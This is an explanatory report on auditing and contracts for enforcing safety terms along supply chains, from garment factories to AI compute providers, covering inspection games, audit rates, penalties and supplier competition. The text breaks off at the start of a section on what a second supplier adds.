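# Audits and contracts for enforcing safety terms across a supply chain, from factory suppliers to AI compute providers

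## What are safety terms, and why must someone check them?

Companies that depend on one another often write safety terms into their contracts, which are clauses that oblige the other party to prevent a stated harm or refrain from a stated use. A clothing brand may require the factories that sew its shirts to keep their fire exits clear. A cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, may forbid its customers to use them for fraud or surveillance. The company that wrote the term is usually not there to see whether the other party keeps it. Researchers have studied this problem mainly for factories, where a buyer checks its suppliers. Firms that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) face a version of it in which the seller checks the buyer.

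The Hong Kong firm Li & Fung arranges manufacturing for retailers. Its 46-page *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2025) requires factories to hold evacuation drills for every shift at least every six months and to keep aisles and stairwells clear. Locked or systematically obstructed emergency exits are a "zero-tolerance" violation, as are bribery and forced labour. A factory with such a violation gets no new orders until it has fixed the problem and passed an unannounced audit, and Li & Fung may bar it permanently.

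Microsoft sets the other sort of term, which bans a use. Customers of Azure, its cloud platform, may not use it for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls it had gathered through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Seven weeks later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had shut off certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

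### Why a signature is not enough

Microsoft's difficulty was hidden action, meaning conduct after signing that the other party cannot observe. Less than three months before the Guardian article, Microsoft had reviewed the same customer with the help of an outside firm (Microsoft, 2025). The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms. Microsoft does not open customers' content in such investigations, to protect their privacy. It followed the same rule in the later review, working from its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Smith acknowledged that some of The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

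Microsoft's investigation did not fully close the gap. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports findings on how much Azure storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and on its use of AI services. Nobody at Microsoft or its law firm examined what the files contained. Microsoft also cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers. Some of the hidden action may have taken place within Microsoft. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026), relying on the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about what the ministry was doing.

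Hidden information is a fact that only one party knows before signing. In the theory of auditing, the most important such fact is compliance cost, which is what it costs a supplier or customer to keep the safety terms. Suppose two factories bid for the same order. One occupies a new building with wide staircases and can keep the exit rules at almost no cost. The other rents three floors of an old block and would have to build a second staircase. Each owner knows their own compliance cost but the buyer doesn't, and both owners will sign.

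The fact a seller lacks is often the customer's true identity. US prosecutors allege that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other men ordered servers with Nvidia's AI chips through a company in Southeast Asia to hide that the machines would go to China (Scannell, 2026, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*). One of the three has since pleaded guilty, while the co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

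Inspections after signing help with hidden action, while hidden information is better tackled before signing, by asking questions or by offering terms that only a supplier with low compliance costs would accept. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover who a customer is, who owns it and what it will use the service for, belong mostly to the earlier stage.

### What the enforcing party can do

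The enforcing party sets the safety term and acts when the other side breaks it. It has four main tools: auditing, paying or withholding payment, demanding corrective action, and ending the contract.

An audit checks whether a site follows the terms by inspecting the site and its records and, often, interviewing its workers. Li & Fung may audit with or without notice, demands full access and interviews workers in confidence. If a supplier refuses entry, Li & Fung presumes it intends to conceal something unless the supplier shows otherwise. Amazon Web Services (AWS 2021), Amazon's cloud business, reserves the right to investigate any suspected violation of its usage policy, and customers agree to help remedy what it finds.

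Contingent payment depends on passing an audit or on no harm coming to light. Li & Fung comes close to this by reserving the right to refuse goods from a factory with a zero-tolerance violation. The factory has already paid for cloth and wages by the time its goods are refused, so a refusal can hurt it more than losing a future order. A cloud company is paid by its customers, so it can withhold service but not payment.

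Corrective action means the repairs that a supplier must make to keep its contract after failing an audit. Deadlines depend on how serious the violation is. After a zero-tolerance finding, a Li & Fung factory with orders in production has seven days to submit a plan and 30 days to make significant progress. For violations one grade less severe, it has 30 days for the plan and six months for the repairs. AWS allows much less time. After it notifies a customer of prohibited content, the customer has two business days to remove the content before AWS may disable it or suspend the service.

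Ending the contract is the most severe enforcement measure, and it also costs the enforcing party. *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks*, a mathematical study of a buyer with many suppliers, accounts for the higher prices the buyer pays when dropping a supplier reduces competition among the rest. Termination hurts the other side less if it can go elsewhere. In the Azure case, Microsoft cites public reports that the Israeli ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

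All four tools apply to the party that signed, but the harm may happen one step further along the supply chain. Enforcing parties therefore add flow-down clauses, which require a party to impose the same terms on its own suppliers, resellers or customers. These clauses are also safety terms, so someone must check them too. Li & Fung's suppliers must assess their own suppliers at least once a year. An AWS customer is responsible for its end users and must immediately suspend any it learns have violated the terms.

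### How much an audit can catch

The useful measure here is audit intensity, the probability that the enforcing party catches a violation. It is the chance of an audit times the chance that the audit finds the violation:

audit intensity = (chance of an audit) × (chance that the audit finds the violation)

If a buyer inspects half of all sites and its inspectors find 60% of violations, audit intensity is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. A buyer with perfect inspectors would reach 30% by visiting only three sites in ten. Whether 30% is enough depends on what compliance costs a supplier and what the supplier stands to lose, so a buyer must work out both before deciding how much to audit.

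The second factor also determines how far to trust a clean report. Suppose 20 of 100 audited factories violate a term, and the inspectors find 60% of violations and raise no false alarms. They catch 12 factories and issue 88 clean reports, 8 of which are wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a violation from 20% to about 9%.

In September 2012, a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi that supplied the German retailer KiK. According to KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), an independent third party had audited the factory four times, and no fire-safety findings were left after the last audit, in December 2011. On 20 August 2012, three weeks before the fire, the factory also received a certificate under SA8000, an international labour standard, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. Walsh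 and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that two inspectors had visited the factory and found that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety. Yet the building had bars on every window and too few fire exits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286*. The organisation behind SA8000 later found that the auditors had overlooked falsified documents and that the factory had kept them out of parts of the site.

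KiK's account is a defence against accusations, and conditions may have worsened after its last audit. Still, if each of four audits had an independent 60% chance of finding a given violation, all four would miss it only about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). But audits of one factory are rarely independent. A forged document that fools one inspector will probably fool the next, and a room closed to one may be closed to all of them, so repeating the same kind of audit adds less than this calculation suggests.

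The Karachi factory had passed audits and also held a certificate, two things people often confuse. In an audit, someone checks one site at one time to answer a question from one enforcing party. Certification is a statement by an outside body, usually based on an audit, that a site meets a published standard, and the site can show it to any buyer. Li & Fung, for example, encourages suppliers to have their environmental management certified under the ISO 14001 standard. Testing checks whether a particular thing works. The same code requires an approved contractor to test the fire alarm every year, but that test doesn't check whether the building's exits are locked.

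Continuous monitoring collects information between visits. Li & Fung runs an anonymous phone survey, with recorded questions in workers' own languages, mainly to pick up signs of forced labour. In the Bangladesh garment industry, the International Accord (2024), a safety agreement signed by clothing companies, relies on worker complaints alongside its inspections. Cloud companies already collect a good deal of this kind of information for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell whether a customer is training a large AI model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the job used. Confirming what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, would take direct access to the customer's code and data, a step Microsoft declined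 to take.

### The AI supply chain

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another, and the other downstream, if the first provides inputs that materially enable the second's AI work. In the simplest version, a chip designer such as Nvidia sits near the top. A server seller such as Super Micro builds the chips into machines. A data-centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling, and a cloud provider rents out the machines' computing time, sometimes through a reseller. A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic uses that time to build AI models, and a deployer puts a model into a product. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) places deployers, which it calls "user-facing providers", at the boundary between AI systems and the public.

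A compute provider is any firm that rents out computing power, whether a cloud company or a data-centre operator. Some, such as CoreWeave, do little else. CoreWeave runs 43 data centres, and according to its *2025 Annual Report*, nine of the ten leading model providers rely on its cloud.

Safety terms can travel in either direction along this chain. The table gives typical examples.

| Link, from seller to buyer | What the buyer gets | Example of a safety term | Who enforces it |
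|---|---|---|---|
| Component factory to server seller or cloud provider | Parts and equipment | Clear fire exits, no forced labour | The buyer |
| Chip designer to server seller | Chips | No resale to barred customers | The seller |
| Server seller to data-centre operator | Servers | No onward shipment to barred countries | The seller |
| Data-centre operator to cloud provider | Space, power, cooling | Physical security of the building | The buyer |
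| Cloud provider to reseller | Computing time to sell on | Same usage rules for end customers | The seller |
| Cloud provider or reseller to model developer | Computing time | No prohibited uses | The seller |
| Model developer to deployer | Access to a model | No prohibited uses | The seller; the buyer too, if it demands proof that the model is safe |

One firm can fill several roles in the supply chain. A cloud provider, for example, may also train models and sell applications. Cen and colleagues extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and concluded that the structure is closer to a network than a line. Their search started from 36 large model providers, so the map is densest around those firms. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that a firm may also host its own equipment, which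 leaves no outside provider to monitor what it runs.

Amazon sets terms as both a buyer and a seller. For its suppliers, it has audit requirements, a building and fire safety programme, corrective action plans and criteria for ending a relationship (Amazon, 2023). For customers who buy computing time through AWS, it bans certain uses and reserves the right to cut them off. Amazon has to replace a factory it drops, and it loses a cloud customer's fees if it cuts that customer off.

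## How much should a buyer audit when compliance costs differ between suppliers?

A supplier that breaks a safety term saves its compliance cost and takes the chance that the buyer finds out. Call the compliance cost k. Call the supplier's loss if the buyer catches it L, which includes everything the supplier then gives up, most often the profit on future orders. With audit intensity a, a violation costs the supplier a × L on average, while complying costs k for certain. A supplier that looks only at its average profit complies if

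a × L ≥ k, or equivalently a ≥ k/L

Suppose a factory must spend $30,000 a year to meet its buyer's fire-safety terms and would lose $100,000 if the buyer caught it breaking them. Then k is $30,000, L is $100,000, and the factory complies if audit intensity is at least 30%. Inspectors who find 60% of violations reach that intensity by visiting in half of all years, but even yearly visits could not deter a factory with a compliance cost above $60,000.

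The condition assumes that inspectors never fail a factory that complied. If they wrongly fail 5% of compliant factories, complying lowers the chance of failing a visit by 55 percentage points instead of 60, and the buyer has to visit in about 55% of years.

This way of thinking about offenders comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), he assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, not in their basic motivation. An owner who keeps a fire exit locked may be no more callous than the owner across the road, and may just have a building that is more expensive to fix.

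### If the buyer makes no promise about audits

The condition gives the audit intensity that would deter a supplier, but the buyer may not audit that much, because audits cost money. Suppose an audit costs the buyer 5, and an undetected violation costs it 50 in compensation and lost sales. For simplicity, suppose also that an audit always detects any violation in time to prevent the harm. The buyer and the supplier each choose without seeing what the other has done. Game theorists call this an inspection game and have applied it to arms control, among other things; *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field.

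| | Buyer audits | Buyer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier complies | Supplier −30, buyer −5 | Supplier −30, buyer 0 |
| Supplier violates | Supplier −100, buyer −5 | Supplier 0, buyer −50 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the buyer always audits, the factory complies, and the buyer wastes 5 a year on audits. If the buyer stops auditing, the factory violates, and auditing becomes worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing course. If a is the chance of an audit, the factory is indifferent when 100 × a = 30, so the buyer audits 30% of the time. The buyer is indifferent when the cost of an audit equals the harm it prevents on average. If v is the chance of a violation, this happens when 5 = 50 × v, so the factory violates 10% of the time.

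The buyer's costs come to 5 a year: 1.5 for audits and 3.5 for the violations it misses (10% × 70% × 50).

If L doubles to 200, the factory is indifferent at an audit rate of 15%, so the buyer audits half as often. The violation rate stays at 10% because L doesn't appear in the buyer's calculation. Undetected violations rise from 7% of years to 8.5%. In this game each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so a harsher penalty for the supplier only changes what the buyer does.

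To reduce violations, the buyer needs to change its own payoffs. Halving the cost of an audit halves the violation rate to 5%. Less reliable inspectors raise the rate. If they find only 60% of violations, auditing a violating factory prevents 30 of harm on average instead of 50, and the factory violates one year in six. The calculation counts only harm to the buyer, which is probably the model's most uncomfortable implication for real supply chains. If a fire would kill workers but the buyer would lose only 10, the violation rate is 50%.

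Some researchers doubt that penalties have no effect. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulate groups of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers instead of calculating. In very large groups, violations and inspections rise and fall in cycles, because inspectors stop inspecting when violations become rare and violations then return. In smaller groups, chance eventually leaves either all citizens violating or none. In these groups, violations are more likely to die out when penalties are either high or barely above the gain from violating than when they are in between. If inspectors are very scarce, the size of the penalty again stops mattering, and the outcome depends on how common violations were at the start. The simulation is a good reason to doubt that penalties do nothing, but it is a poor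 guide to setting them, because its all-or-nothing outcomes are hard to reconcile with any real supplier base.

### Committing to an audit rate

Suppose the buyer commits to auditing the factory in 30% of years, meaning that it announces this rate before the factory acts and does not change it afterwards. If the factory believes the announcement, it no longer gains by violating, so it complies every year. The buyer audits as often as before, but it now spends 30% × 5 = 1.5 a year instead of losing 5. The saving of 3.5 is the harm from violations that no longer happen. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves that this holds for any two-by-two game of this shape and credits the observation to the game theorist Michael Maschler.

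With commitment, the buyer can also audit less when L is higher. If L doubles to 200, an announced rate of 15% is enough and the audit bill falls to 0.75. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a general version: when the penalty rises by some factor, the auditor can cut its audit rate by the same factor without changing anyone's behaviour. They study people who claim benefits from an agency, such as applicants for US disability and old-age payments who must have less than $2,000 in countable assets.

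At an audit rate of exactly 30%, the factory is indifferent between complying and violating. *Recursive Inspection Games* assumes that an indifferent party complies, because the inspector could always raise its rate slightly. Das and colleagues instead assume that the party does whatever is worst for the inspector. In one of their examples, a false claim brings 1 more than a true one but lowers the payoff by 4 if the agency finds out, so the threshold is 25%. Just above that rate, everyone is truthful and the agency's payoff is close to 1.875, but at exactly 25% it can be as low as 0.25.

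A buyer only has estimates of k and L, so it should audit somewhat more than the calculated minimum. For the factory, ten extra points of audit intensity cost 0.5 a year, while falling just short of 30% costs about 35 a year, because the factory then violates every year and the buyer misses about 70% of the violations.

The hard part is keeping the promise to audit. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) gives two reasons. Once the other side has acted on the contract, a costly audit may no longer be in the auditor's interest. And if audits are random, outsiders can hardly tell whether the auditor is keeping to its promised rate. In the factory example, every supplier complies, so audits find no violations, and a buyer that wants to save money will want to skip them. A supplier that expects this goes back to violating the safety terms.

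One remedy is to make the random draw public. *Recursive Inspection Games* describes a hypothetical "roulette wheel" whose odds both sides can verify. A buyer with 100 suppliers could similarly draw 30 names a year in front of witnesses and publish the number of audits it carried out. Another remedy is to delegate the audits. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, finds that a government can do as well as if it had fully committed by handing its tax-audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly visible totals. Tying the government itself to the same totals does not work as well. A buyer could use a simple version of this idea by paying an audit firm in advance for 30 visits, so that skipping a visit saves no money.

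### Suppliers with different compliance costs

Suppose a buyer can commit to audit rates in advance and has three suppliers, with compliance costs of 10, 30 and 60. Each would lose 100 if the buyer caught it violating the terms. If inspectors miss nothing, the buyer can deter all three by auditing them with yearly probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, which averages one audit a year in total. A buyer that audits every supplier at the same rate needs a rate of 60% to deter all three, or 1.8 audits a year on average. At 5 per audit, the targeted plan costs 5 a year and the uniform plan costs 9.

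The gap matters more when the budget is too small for full compliance.

| Budget in points | Complying suppliers, targeted audits | Rate if uniform | Complying suppliers, uniform audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | k = 10 and 30 | 13% | k = 10 |
| 60 | k = 10 and 30 | 20% | k = 10 |
| 90 | k = 10 and 30 | 30% | k = 10 and 30 |
| 100 | All three | 33% | k = 10 and 30 |
| 180 | All three | 60% | All three |

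With 60 points, the targeting buyer has 20 left after deterring the two suppliers with lower compliance costs. Using those 20 on the third supplier will not make it comply, but the buyer will catch it one year in five and prevent that year's harm.

Targeting can help even when all suppliers are alike. Suppose 100 factories each have a compliance cost of 30, and the buyer can do 20 audits a year. If the buyer spreads the audits evenly, each factory has a 20% chance of being audited, and all 100 violate. If the buyer instead announces that 66 factories each have a 30% chance of being audited and that it won't audit the other 34, the 66 comply. This leaves 34 unprevented violations a year instead of 80, though a buyer might not want to defend the choice after a fire at one of the unaudited factories.

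Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, recommend spreading audits evenly. They study people who apply for a benefit partly on the basis of self-reported information. In their main case, every successful lie is worth the same and costs nothing to tell. If the agency audits one type of claim less, applicants will lie about that instead, so it should audit all suspicious claims at the same rate, always audit claims that must be false, and never audit claims that must be true. This minimises the most that anyone can gain by lying. An even 20% audit rate does well on that measure, since it cuts each factory's gain from violating from 30 to 10, but it doesn't stop any factory from violating. A buyer that wants to know how many of its factories have working fire exits should care about the threshold at which audits deter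 violations.

Das and colleagues find a similar sharp threshold in their setting. In their 25% example, if an agency has 100 claimants and at most 25 audits, no way of assigning the audits can rule out an outcome in which everyone makes the higher claim, whether or not it is true.

So far each violation has done the same harm. Suppose instead that the supplier with a compliance cost of 60 runs a dye works full of solvents, where a violation would cost the buyer 200, against 50 at the other two. The buyer should then compare the harm prevented per point of audit intensity:

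- k = 10: 50/10 = 5 per point
- k = 30: 50/30 = 1.7 per point
- k = 60: 200/60 = 3.3 per point

With 70 points, the buyer should deter the cheapest supplier and the dye works and leave the middle one unaudited, which prevents 250 of harm a year. With 60 points, following the ranking would put 10 on the cheapest supplier and leave only 50 for the dye works, which would go on violating. The buyer does better to put all 60 into the dye works and prevent 200. Because auditing a supplier too little to deter it prevents no harm, a buyer with a tight budget has to compare whole plans, not just work down a list.

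The buyer can also change how much it orders. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) analyses how to divide a good among people who all want as much as possible when the divider can audit only some of them. The best scheme combines targeted random audits with amounts that differ from what the divider would ideally give. Factories competing for orders are in a similar position, so a buyer short of inspectors might give smaller orders to factories it cannot check.

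### When the buyer cannot see compliance costs

The analysis so far assumes that the buyer knows each supplier's compliance cost, but buyers usually don't. Suppose the buyer knows that one of its three suppliers has a cost of 10, one of 30 and one of 60, but not which is which. It then has to audit all three at the same rate. At 60% everyone complies and the buyer pays 9 a year, 4 more than under the targeted plan. At 30% it would save 4.5 on audits but suffer 35 of harm from the supplier with the highest cost. When audits are cheap compared with the harm, auditing too much is better than auditing too little. The buyer would do better at 30%, with one supplier violating, only if an audit cost more than about 39 instead of 5.

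A buyer can recover some of the 4 by using a supplier's size, past audit results or sector to estimate its compliance cost. None of these signals measures k directly, and some affect the required audit intensity in opposite ways. A large factory spreads the price of a staircase over more shirts, which lowers its compliance cost per order. But it probably also depends less on any one buyer, which lowers L and raises the audit intensity it needs. Sector distinguishes dye works from sewing floors, but not two sewing floors on the same street.

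Past audit failures are more informative about a supplier's compliance cost than past passes. If a supplier knew that audit intensity was 30%, stood to lose 100 and violated anyway, its compliance cost was above 30 or it misjudged the odds. In either case the buyer should audit that supplier more intensively. A separate literature covers how to adjust the intensity from year to year. A pass is harder to interpret because, at 30%, suppliers with costs of 10 and 30 both pass, and a violator sometimes does too. Costs also change. Once a factory has built a required staircase, for example, it has already paid most of the cost of complying.

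A moderately accurate signal of compliance cost is worth using mainly where audits are expensive or the harm from violations is small. Suppose compliance costs 10 for half of 100 suppliers and 60 for the other half, and the buyer sorts them into two groups of 50 by the age of their buildings. It audits the old buildings at 60% and the new ones at 10%. Compared with auditing everyone at 60%, this saves 25 audits, worth 125 if each audit costs 5. But each high-cost supplier in the new buildings will violate, causing 45 a year in harm that the buyer misses. The saving covers only two such mistakes, so the signal has to place at least 48 of the 50 high-cost suppliers correctly. If audits cost 20 each, the saving would cover 11 mistakes.

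Suppliers that admit to high compliance costs get more audits, so every supplier will claim low costs and the buyer can't learn the true costs just by asking. Estornell and colleagues prove a version of this for benefit claims. Without audits, a scoring rule gives people no reason to lie only if it ignores everything they say about themselves.

A supplier's answers become useful once the buyer can pay to check them. Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on costly state verification set out the standard model. A borrower knows how well a project went, and the lender can find out only by paying for an inspection. In Townsend's basic contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. The lender therefore spends nothing on inspections when the project goes well. A borrower who can pay gains nothing by claiming otherwise, because the claim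 triggers an inspection.

The buyer could ask each of the 100 suppliers for its compliance cost, audit those that claim a low cost at 10% and the rest at 60%, and check the building records of some that claim a low cost. A supplier with a cost of 60 that tells the truth pays 60 to comply. If it lies and the buyer doesn't check its records, it violates and loses 10 on average. If a check exposes the lie and the buyer ends the contract, it loses 100. Lying is no longer cheaper than complying once the buyer checks about 56% of the low-cost claims. That means 28 record checks a year to save 25 audits, which is worthwhile if a record check costs less than about nine-tenths of an audit. A desk review of building plans is normally much cheaper than a factory visit, so the checks look worthwhile.

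These checks are deliberately random. Mookherjee and Png (1989) show in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* that, under very general conditions, someone who can verify incomes at a cost should audit some reports at random instead of following a fixed rule, and should reward people whose reports prove truthful. A reward deters violations in the same way as a penalty, because a supplier caught violating loses it. If a factory gets a bonus of 50 for passing an audit, a violation now costs it 150 when the buyer visits, and the required audit intensity falls from 30% to 20%. The bonus costs the buyer 10 a year on average, which it would have to deduct from the basic price to come out ahead. Other contracts give suppliers several offers to choose from, designed so that their choices reveal their costs.

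### Suppliers who comply a little

So far, the factory either keeps the safety term or breaks it. Many suppliers comply only partly, and then the best number of audits depends on how far short they fall. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, work this out for machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of certain people's data from a trained AI model without retraining it from scratch. Privacy law in the EU and China lets people demand deletion. More thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company running it is tempted to do it only partially. The auditor runs statistical tests, each at a cost, and treats one failed test as a violation. The company then pays a fine and must redo the work to a minimum standard.

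The variable ε measures sloppiness. The higher it is, the more the deleted data may still influence the model. Lin and colleagues' formula gives the results below for a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, both among the values they simulate. The fractions are averages for an auditor who varies the number of tests.

| Sloppiness (ε) | Best number of tests | Chance of catching the company |
|---|---|---|
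| 0.05 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

As a company gets sloppier, the number of tests worth running rises and then falls, while the chance of catching it keeps rising. Testing a very thorough company isn't worth the money because there is almost nothing to find. A moderately sloppy company takes many tests to catch, and a very sloppy one takes only a few. A similar pattern seems likely in factories, where one short visit will reveal a chained exit but several careful ones may miss a staircase slightly narrower than the code allows.

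In equilibrium, as the share of data that people want deleted grows, unlearning hurts the model more and the company does it less well. Yet if fines and deletion requests are both high enough, the auditor's best response is to test less. Lin and colleagues point out that China, with steep fines, reduced its required audits in 2025, while some EU countries with milder fines increased theirs. This comparison is weak support, because China and the EU differ in many other ways.

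In this model, an auditor that announces its number of tests in advance always does better by its own measure. But if it cares enough about money compared with compliance, it commits to fewer tests, and the company becomes less careful. This can't happen with the all-or-nothing factory, because a buyer that drops below the threshold loses all compliance at once. The auditor in this model also keeps the fines, which gives it a reason to over-audit when it cannot commit. A buyer that punishes by withdrawing orders collects no fines, so the result on commitment probably applies less well to supply chains than the one about the number of tests.

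### Why the penalty can't simply go up

Only the product of a and L matters for deterrence, so a buyer that can commit might raise L and stop auditing almost entirely. At L = 1,000, the factory with a compliance cost of 30 needs an audit intensity of 3%. At L = 10,000 it needs 0.3%, or one catch in more than 300 years. Economists trace this argument to Becker's approach, in which catching people costs much more than threatening them. But Becker also reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of punishment affects offending more than its severity does, and says he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. If that holds for factory owners too, an audit intensity of 3% with L = 1,000 deters less than 30% with L = 100, even though the product is the same.

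A supplier also can't lose more than it has. Economists call this limited liability, and recent audit models include it as a cap. In *Tight Samurai Accountant* (2025), an agent with private wealth makes an advance payment. The principal can take no more than that payment without an audit, and no more than the agent's total wealth with one. If a contract sets damages at 10,000 for a factory worth 80, L is at most 80. If the factory's compliance cost is 60, the buyer needs an audit intensity of at least 75%, however high the contractual damages are.

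Governments can deter violations with fewer audits because they can impose larger fines. China can fine a company that exports without a licence five to ten times its illicit turnover, according to Das and colleagues. If all of that turnover counts as gain, an audit intensity of 10% to 20% is enough to deter. Virginia charges drivers who evade a toll the toll itself plus up to $100, so for a $5 toll the threshold is just under 5% at the maximum penalty. A private buyer can rarely collect fines that large, and its main threat is to stop buying.

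Even where the penalty can rise, raising it may have little effect. In the unlearning model, a higher fine makes the company more thorough, but each increase achieves less than the one before because the last traces of data are the most expensive to remove. In Lin and colleagues' simulations, which include fines as high as 30, most of the improvement comes before the fine reaches about 2.

For most suppliers, then, L can be no larger than the profit they would lose on the buyer's orders before they could replace them. A factory that makes a profit of 50 a year from a buyer and would need two years to find another has an L of 100. If it could find one in six months, L would be 25, and with a compliance cost of 30 it would violate even if the buyer caught it every time. A buyer that bargains down the price also weakens its own threat. If the factory's profit falls from 50 to 40 a year, L drops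 from 100 to 80, and the audit intensity needed to keep the fire exits open rises from 30% to 37.5%.

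## Does competition between suppliers reduce the need to audit?

Competition between suppliers tends to lower prices and give the buyer alternatives. Lower prices weaken the buyer's threat to leave, but a second supplier strengthens it, because the buyer can then drop a factory without running short of shirts.

The strongest result in favour of competition comes from Rikhtehgar Berenji's (2019) University of Oregon doctoral dissertation, *How Can Buyers Engage Suppliers to Be More Socially and Environmentally Responsible?*, which finds that a buyer with two competing suppliers needs no audits.

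### Two suppliers with opposite strengths

One supplier, the "cheap producer", has low production costs but a high compliance cost. It might run a big, efficient factory in an old block with too few staircases. The other, the "cheap complier", has higher production costs but a low compliance cost. It might run a smaller workshop in a new building.

In this example, the buyer can resell each unit at a market price of 10. The cheap producer makes a unit for 4, and full compliance would cost it 60. The cheap complier makes a unit for 6, and full compliance would cost it 20. A supplier can also spend only part of its full compliance cost, and spending half gives it a 50% chance of ending up compliant.

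Events run in this order:

1. The buyer sets an audit intensity for each supplier and pays for it.
2. Both suppliers choose their compliance effort at the same time.
3. The audits take place. A compliant supplier always passes, and a violator fails with a probability equal to the audit intensity. A supplier that fails gets no order.
4. The suppliers that passed quote prices.
5. The buyer places its order.

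If the buyer orders from a violator, the public always finds out through the press or campaign groups. The buyer then loses all its sales but still has to pay for the goods. The supplier also bears an exposure cost, here 500, which Rikhtehgar Berenji assumes is far larger than either compliance cost and larger than any profit on the order. A buyer that orders from neither supplier has a fallback source, but it costs the market price, so the buyer earns nothing.

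### From the orders back to the audits

Each party anticipates what the others will do later, so we solve the game by starting with the last decision.

When the buyer places its order, it knows which suppliers passed the audit but not which are compliant. Let θ be the probability that a supplier that passed is compliant. A unit is worth 10 to the buyer if the supplier is compliant and nothing if it isn't, so the buyer pays at most 10θ per unit. Between two suppliers, it picks the one for which 10θ minus the price is larger. It never splits the order, because it would lose the whole market if either supplier violated the terms.

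**Prices.** The lowest price a supplier can accept covers its production cost plus its expected exposure cost, spread over the D units of the order:

lowest price = production cost + (1 − θ) × 500/D

Suppose the order is for 40 units, the cheap complier is certain to be compliant, and the cheap producer has a 90% chance of being compliant. The cheap complier can lower its price to 6 a unit. The cheap producer can lower its price to 4 + 0.1 × 500/40 = 5.25, but the buyer values its goods at only 9, so its best offer leaves the buyer 3.75 a unit. The cheap complier can leave the buyer up to 4, so it wins the order at a price of about 6.25. The 10% doubt about compliance outweighs the cheap producer's production advantage of 2 a unit.

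A supplier either complies fully or makes no effort, because partial compliance is less profitable. Suppose the cheap producer has no rival for the 40 units and cuts its effort from 100% to 90%. It saves 6 in compliance cost, but the buyer now pays 9 a unit instead of 10, which costs the supplier 40, and the expected exposure cost rises by 50.

Whether full compliance is worthwhile depends on what the rival does. If the rival has stayed out, the supplier can charge the full 10. The cheap producer then earns 6 a unit and needs to sell 10 units to cover its compliance cost of 60, while the cheap complier earns 4 a unit and needs to sell 5 to cover its compliance cost of 20. If the cheap complier has already complied, the cheap producer can undercut it by charging just below 6. It then earns about 2 a unit, so it covers its compliance cost only if demand is above 30. The cheap complier can never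 undercut a compliant cheap producer, whose unit cost is lower.

The supplier that expects to lose does not invest, so the winner has no serious rival when it quotes a price. It charges 10, the price at which the buyer resells, so the buyer makes no profit. Audits would add a cost without changing either supplier's effort, because the audit intensities drop out of the conditions above. The buyer therefore audits neither supplier, and one supplier complies fully and takes the whole profit.

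| Demand | Cheap producer's profit if it alone complies | Cheap complier's profit if it alone complies | Cheap producer's profit if both comply | Who gets the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −36 | −4 | −52 | Nobody |
| 8 | −12 | 12 | −44 | Cheap complier |
| 12 | 12 | 28 | −36 | Either |
| 20 | 60 | 60 | −20 | Either |
| 28 | 108 | 92 | −4 | Either |
| 40 | 180 | 140 | 20 | Cheap producer |

Below 5 units of demand nobody contracts. From 5 to 10 the cheap complier wins, and above 30 the cheap producer does.

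When demand is between 10 and 30, there are two stable outcomes, and the supplier that everyone expects to comply wins, even if the other would earn more. At a demand of 28, for example, the supplier with lower production costs would earn 108 by winning, while the supplier with lower compliance costs would earn 92. But if the supplier with lower compliance costs has already invested, the other would lose 4 by challenging it, so it stays out.

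The market price also matters. At a price of 6.5 instead of 10, the cheap complier earns only 0.5 a unit and needs to sell 40 units to cover its compliance cost. The cheap producer needs to sell only 24 to cover its own, so the cheap complier never wins.

### What the second supplier adds

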